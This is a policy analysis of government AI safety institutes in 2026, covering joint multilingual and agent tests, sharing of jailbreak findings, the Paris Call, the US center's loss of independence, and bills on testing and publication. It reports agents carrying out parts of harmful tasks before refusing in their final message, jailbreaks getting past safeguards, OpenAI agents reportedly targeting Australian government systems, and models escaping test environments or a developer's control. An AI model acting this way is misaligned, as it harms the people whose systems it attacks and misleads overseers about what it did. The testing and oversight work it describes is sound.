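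Britain's loss of early access in September also weakens Reynolds's argument, because Britain had not passed such a law. However, a law might not have restored that access. A company may resist a White House request more easily if it can point to a legal duty in Britain, but it cannot ignore an American export control. Anthropic was also offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so a British rule that applied when a developer entered the British market would not have covered that model.

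### The Network's joint tests

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By then, American, British and Singaporean experts had led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. Teams measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made claims that a supplied text did not support. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, which was a problem for governments hoping to rely on each other's scores.

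Singapore and Japan then led an exercise to test models in different languages, and the Network published the results in 2025. The participants translated prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and gave them to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They used the prompts to seek help with crimes, private information or copyrighted material, and some prompts included jailbreaks. A language model graded the responses, and people who spoke each language checked the grades. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and jailbreaks were an especially common way to get past them.

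A difference of a few percentage points in refusal rates can matter. If a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests in English and 90 percent in Telugu, it complies twice as often in Telugu, with ten requests in a hundred rather than five. Few developers are likely to check for this gap as carefully as a government whose residents speak the language.

Another exercise, in July 2025, tested models working as agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, again in several languages. Britain led tests of hacking ability, in which teams varied settings such as the number of attempts. The agents behaved safely less often than the chatbots had in the language exercise. An agent might refuse in its final message after carrying out part of the harmful task, so testers also had to read the record of its actions. Human readers also caught mistakes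 made by the automatic graders.

These exercises were mainly about methods. They did not certify any model, and most used models that any participant could obtain. The Network's best practice guide of July 2026 turns some of the lessons into a common procedure. If testers record their methods as it recommends, an official in Nairobi can judge whether a British result applies to the version of the model that Kenyans use. The guide is voluntary and gives no member a right to another member's findings.

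### Sharing sensitive results

Those findings are often the most useful part. If the UK institute discovers a jailbreak that gets a popular chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen, every country where the chatbot is available faces the same risk. Without sharing, ten institutes could each spend months looking for the same flaw, and some might never find it. Comparing results can also expose errors, such as when two teams get different scores for the same model.

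But a working jailbreak is dangerous, and each additional recipient could leak it. Developers supply unreleased models on confidential terms and may offer less if they expect ten governments to see the results. National security agencies may also object, because detailed results can reveal what they know about weapons or which of their networks are vulnerable. Members' interests can also conflict. If an institute reports a flaw in an American model to the whole Network, foreign governments could exploit it before the developer fixes it.

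Telecompaper reports that the British government wants to limit international information sharing under its cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would exclude Network members Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The limit applies to information gathered under the bill and may not cover the institute's own tests, but it shows which partners ministers are inclined to trust with sensitive material.

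Members can share part of a result. The institute that finds a jailbreak could tell the developer how the jailbreak works, and tell the other members only which model is affected, how serious the problem is and when a fix is due. A hospital regulator could then warn its hospitals without knowing the prompt. This works less well for models with downloadable weights, since the developer cannot fix downloaded copies, and the warning may encourage others to look for the flaw.

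### The Paris Call

Canada announced on November 9, 2026, that it had joined Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Cohere. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, provide early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. The signatories also promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of advanced models and to develop common technical standards.

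The declaration describes the risks as "inherently global" and states that no country, company or international organization can manage them alone. But the American and Chinese governments did not sign it, nor did Google or Meta. Of the Network's nine member countries, only Canada and France were initial signatories. Britain, which hosts the best-funded institute and wants its own agreement in 2027, was not one of them. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

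Nichols notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A promise to permit "some" testing could also let a company choose the tester, the model and the date. A company might keep its promise by letting a private firm test a model already on sale, which would not help a government that is worried about the next model.

The pledge adds less in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the EU's AI Act already imposes similar duties, than in Canada, which has no comparable law. Canadian officials can now cite OpenAI's public promise when they ask the company for information. If the White House repeated its September request, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to choose between keeping the pledge, which carries no known penalty for breaking it, and complying with a government that had already restricted their releases.

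### Choices for a state without a leading developer

Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor an institute as large as Britain's. They can combine several ways of getting information about foreign models, each of which has different weaknesses.

| Choice | What the state can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own access agreement | Answers to its own questions before release, possibly from a version without safeguards | The developer or its home government can stop the access |
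| An ally's tests | Results from a better-equipped institute at little cost | The ally chooses the tests and decides what to share |
| Joint tests | How models behave in local languages, and whether different teams get similar results | Members must agree on a model, and have mostly used public ones |
| Tests of public models | Anything it can afford to test, with freedom to publish | Results come after release, and hosted models usually have safeguards on |

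Governments learn the most from an access agreement, but developers cannot easily give one to every government. If each of the Network's ten members wanted two weeks alone with a new model, testing would take 20 weeks, and by then the developer might have finished the model's successor. Simultaneous testing would avoid the delay, but it would give more people access to an unreleased model and require more support from the developer. A small state therefore needs to offer something that larger institutes lack, such as expertise in a language or an industry.

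Relying on an ally's testing costs less, but the ally's problems then affect the state too. A government that relied on British results in September would have lost early information about Mythos 5.1 when Britain did. The ally may also have different concerns, as the US center did when it tested for Chinese political influence but not American influence.

A state can always test public models, as Estonia and Taiwan did with Chinese ones, but the strongest models are usually hosted, and without special access a state can test those only as a customer would. It makes sense for most countries to test public models routinely, work jointly on local languages, and ask a larger ally about the few risks that only special access can reveal.

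### What Australia's institute could do

News reports in September 2026 identified Australian government systems as targets of OpenAI agents. Australia is better connected than most countries that import their AI models, through the Network, the Five Eyes and its institute's agreement with the UK institute. However, its institute cannot order OpenAI to hand over the agents' records.

The institute could start with evidence already in Australia. Government agencies should have logs of attempts to enter their systems, and the institute could help the country's cybersecurity specialists work out what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's records would contain the agents' instructions, their reasoning and their other targets. Australia would have to ask for these records, as Canada did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, whereas the European Commission can demand documents under the AI Act.

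It could also build a simulated government network and run OpenAI's public models on it. If no agent left the permitted area in 100 runs, the institute could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate in that setting was below 3 percent. This result would help an agency planning to use those models, but it would be much weaker evidence about the incident if the agents involved had used an unreleased model or worked without the usual safeguards.

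Britain might help with methods or advice on what to ask OpenAI, though an agreement on methods and research does not necessarily cover confidential results. OpenAI's pledge in the Paris Call to give early warnings could also help, but Australia was not among the initial signatories, and it is unclear whom the company would have to warn.

The Home Affairs Department has firmer legal powers. In 2025 it ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, and it could presumably do the same with OpenAI's products. The threat of a ban might persuade OpenAI to release its records, since the company wants government customers. However, a ban would not stop an agent from attacking the agencies' systems from outside, because the agent would not need to be installed on them.

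## 2026: whom the US center answers to and what safety bodies must report

Britain and Australia depend on American companies for early access to the strongest models. The US center is closer to those companies than any foreign institute, but no law specifies what it must do with its findings. In 2026 it lost two directors in about three months and stopped publishing evaluations. By November, its staff were reportedly answering to the White House.

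### Two directors and a small budget

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge of the center in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the NIST director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

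Accounts of Fall's departure differ. A Commerce Department official said the appointment was interim from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In a letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cite reports that the White House forced him out. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none on November 8, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026).

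The center's funding is modest for its list of tasks. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer's estimate of about a sixth also counts loan money. Both estimates imply that the UK institute's budget is $80 million to $90 million.

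The center's latest name, CAISSI, reflects President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Its parent agency, NIST, has adopted the term too. *Super intelligence* (2017) is the new title of NIST's long-standing web page on AI, which was last modified on September 30, the day after Trump issued an executive order on the subject.

### The end of published evaluations

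In May the Commerce Department removed a web page section about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. That cannot have been a complete ban, because the center published its report on GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 on July 23.

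In the committee's August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, its senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, complained mainly that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the 2025 AI Action Plan. The restriction may have applied only to those results, which would explain the July reports on capabilities and safeguards. Khanna asked for reasons by September 1. By November, according to the Associated Press, the center had stopped publishing its research.

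These accounts include no public explanation from the administration. The administration was delaying other measures against Chinese technology companies to avoid friction with Beijing, which might explain the missing censorship results but not the silence about American models.

Some of the center's work still reaches the public through a company. On October 28, Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, released a chemistry benchmark it developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing materials, where the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models often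 recognized that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway.

The research is useful, and the government chose the subject. But Scale published the results, and a company that sells testing services has its own reasons for choosing what to release. The partnership does not show that the center could publish a finding the administration disliked.

### What the center can require

The center still has no power over developers, and neither they nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. It can test downloaded weights without permission, but the events of 2026 suggest that it needs the administration's consent to publish the results.

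The Commerce Department has much stronger powers, and it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its technical abilities. But the evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

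### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press based its November report on two former government officials, who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy that served the public. The White House has a conflict of interest because it negotiated a voluntary safety agreement with six large companies, and a bad result for one of their models would also reflect badly on its own policy.

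Others argue that working closely with the White House could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports the point about influence, since the people who made it were close to the president and the testers were not. Being close to political leaders does not by itself stop a body from publishing. As Transformer notes, the UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute published an assessment of a new Chinese model as recently as December.

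The restrictions on publishing began by the summer, before the reported change in whom the center answers to, so its formal place in the Commerce Department had not protected it from them. Moving closer to the White House may therefore have reduced its independence less than critics suggest. But an informal arrangement leaves little record of who asked for a change to a report, and by November there was no sign that the move had brought the center more money.

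### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

In August the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some parts may need to stay secret, such as the questions in a biological weapons test, but without the rest, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, how long the tests take or who sees the results. Those details mattered to Britain that month, when the White House asked two developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

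On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

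A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, implements the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and none of its four leaders runs the center or NIST. It adopted a charter in October. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

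On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. A plan for technical controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons is due by the same date, according to 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). The companies have until the end of January to set minimum standards for their internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January dates for reviews by company boards.

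Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing these dates. Outside auditors could still be valuable, because they may see internal records that the center has no right to demand. Their independence will depend on their contracts. If a company can replace an auditor after a critical report, the auditor has a reason to soften it. An auditor who may report only to the company's board cannot warn the public. In November the administration had not yet said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

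### Bills to put the center in statute

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) has come closest to giving the center a legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on June 18 with sponsors from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The comparison below uses the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text that the committee adopted, as it stood before a few smaller amendments.

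The other two bills are the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu introduced with Obernolte, and the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from Senator Mark Warner. Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role in testing and NIST a supporting one.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act | Secure A.I. Development Act |
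|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Test models, improve their security, support voluntary standards | Research testing methods, run benchmarks, lead a group of outside experts | A NIST registry of advanced models, a risk board, and testing through the NSA |
| Funding | Authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | Authorizes $10 million for fiscal year 2027 | No amount in the testing provisions |
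| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary; companies need not share data | Compulsory, at least 21 days before release, including the weights |
| Confidentiality | Companies' information stays secret unless they consent to its release; no US government body may use it to regulate them | No US government body may use companies' information to regulate them | Limits on what researchers may publish, to protect classified and proprietary information |
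| Reports to Congress | Yearly, on the budget, goals, staffing gaps, emerging capabilities and foreign competition | Yearly, on the budget and goals; one report on the expert group | None in the testing provisions |
| Foreign models | Tests models from "foreign adversaries"; no access agreements with developers located there | No specific provision | Covers any advanced model entering US commerce |
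| Status | Passed committee in June; no later action known | Sent to seven committees in April; no later action known | Introduced; no later action known |

All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

The bill only authorizes funding up to these amounts, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that capped new funding authorizations. The bill also limits the center to 15 technical experts hired under its special pay rules. Obernolte proposed removing that limit, but withdrew that amendment as well.

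H.R. 9363 deals most directly with foreign models. It takes its definition of foreign adversaries from an existing law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director would compare models from those countries with American ones and could share information with similar institutes outside those countries. French and Canadian models fall outside the two groups that the bill tells the center to test, but the director could choose to test them as other "relevant" systems.

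The bill's confidentiality rule could also make published results one-sided. The center can test a Chinese model's downloaded weights without confidential information from the developer, so it could publish the results freely. But an American company that supplied an unreleased model could refuse to let the center release anything it had shared. Lawyers might disagree about whether a test score counts as the company's information, but a cautious center would probably ask for consent before publishing one.

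One reasonable argument for the rule is that a company may tell testers about a weakness more readily if a regulator cannot use that information against it. However, if a company's documents revealed that a model could escape from its test environment, the center could warn other officials, but the rule would prevent them from using those documents to regulate the company's activity. They would need to find the evidence some other way.

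Warner's bill takes a more forceful approach to access. A developer that released an advanced model without giving the NSA access could be fined at least $100,000 a day. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and let the agency examine it. These fines could work against a hosted American service, but much less well against a Chinese company that had already posted its model's weights.

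In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act. It proposed $100 million a year for the center from fiscal year 2027 to 2029. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would also license private auditors, and that AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. These developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

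### Anthropic's leaked proposal

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

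Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they examined, provided the payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. None of the three bills in the table sets a deadline for reporting a dangerous finding. However, the government could still keep the warning from the public.

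Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it reflected policies the company had promoted since June. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company said after the criticism that it would revise the text.

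### What safety bodies must report

None of the five bodies below has a known legal duty to publish the result of every model test. Their governments report to legislatures on spending and policy, but those reports may not include the test results.

| Body | What it must publish about models | Regular reports | Can the government hold a result back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | No legal duty; the AI Action Plan asks for evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate" | No statutory report by the center; the two House bills would require one each year | Yes, and the administration reportedly did so in 2026 |
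| UK institute | No duty | No statutory report by the institute; its host ministry reports to Parliament each year | Yes; no statute protects publication |
| Canadian institute | No duty | No statutory report by the institute; its host department reports to Parliament each year | Yes; it can advise the minister privately |
| European AI Office | A current list of models with systemic risk, but not each evaluation | The Commission must review the AI Act for the European Parliament and Council by August 2029, then every four years | Yes, the Commission can; it must also protect trade secrets |
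| South Korean institute | No duty in the article that provides for it | No separate report in that article | Probably; the article gives its findings no protection |

The EU's duties are the strongest, but they would not necessarily reveal a bad test result. A model can appear on the list because of the computation used to train it, whether or not the AI Office has tested it. A review every four years is also far too slow for products that developers replace every few months.

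Some regulators in other fields routinely publish their findings. Canada's federal privacy commissioner reports to Parliament every year, and in 2026 he published findings against OpenAI along with the company's deadlines for making changes. American car safety regulators run crash tests and publish the data. When publication is routine, regulators don't need a special political decision to release a bad result, and it is easier to notice if they withhold one.

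### Which protections would work

A statute would make the US center harder to close, but H.R. 9363 would not have guaranteed publication in 2026, because it provides only that the director "may" publish evaluations. That would still give a director a legal basis for publishing, which is some improvement on the present arrangement. The bill would also let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council without changing whom the center reports to. But the Commerce Department would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so the White House could still have removed Burns after four days.

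Fixed terms help protect officials who expect to publish bad news. Canada's privacy commissioner serves for seven years, and the cabinet can remove him only if both houses of Parliament ask it to. Warner's proposed risk board would have terms of up to three years, and the bill names only a few grounds for removing members. However, the board would only design evaluations and recommend good practice, and these protections would not cover the NSA staff who tested the models. In the United States, strict limits on dismissal might also face a constitutional challenge. A fixed term also does not prevent an office from losing powers. Canada plans to move the commissioner's private-sector role to a new body.

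More money would let the center test more models and pay its experts better, but it would not have solved the problem of 2026, because releasing a finished report costs very little. A fee on developers could make the center less dependent on annual appropriations. A compulsory fee set by law would be safer than a voluntary one, which companies could withhold to punish the center for critical findings.

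A publication deadline would address delays most directly. The center reportedly tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but published nothing about it until September 30. A rule requiring the center to publish within 60 days of testing would have led to a report by about the end of March. American companies considering the model would have learned six months earlier how easily attackers could hijack it.

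Deadlines have drawbacks. Some findings would help criminals if published too soon, testers might avoid a deadline by calling their work preliminary, and companies might share less. A law could reduce these problems by letting the center withhold a dangerous prompt or a company's trade secrets while still publishing its main conclusion. It could also require ministers to give a legislative committee written reasons if they wanted to withhold the conclusion too.

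If the center found in January that an unreleased American model could attack a hospital network without human help, H.R. 9363 would let the director warn the National Security Council immediately but would not require anyone to tell the public. The commerce secretary would be responsible for a yearly report to Congress, due in early May if the president submitted a budget in early February. By then the developer might have been selling the model for months. The report must cover emerging capabilities but need not name the model.

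A modest addition would be a public register in which the center records that it has tested a model and when it expects to publish, without revealing the result. This would not force the government to release anything, but members of Congress would know which missing reports to ask about. If a developer needed to keep an unreleased model secret, the entry could appear after launch.
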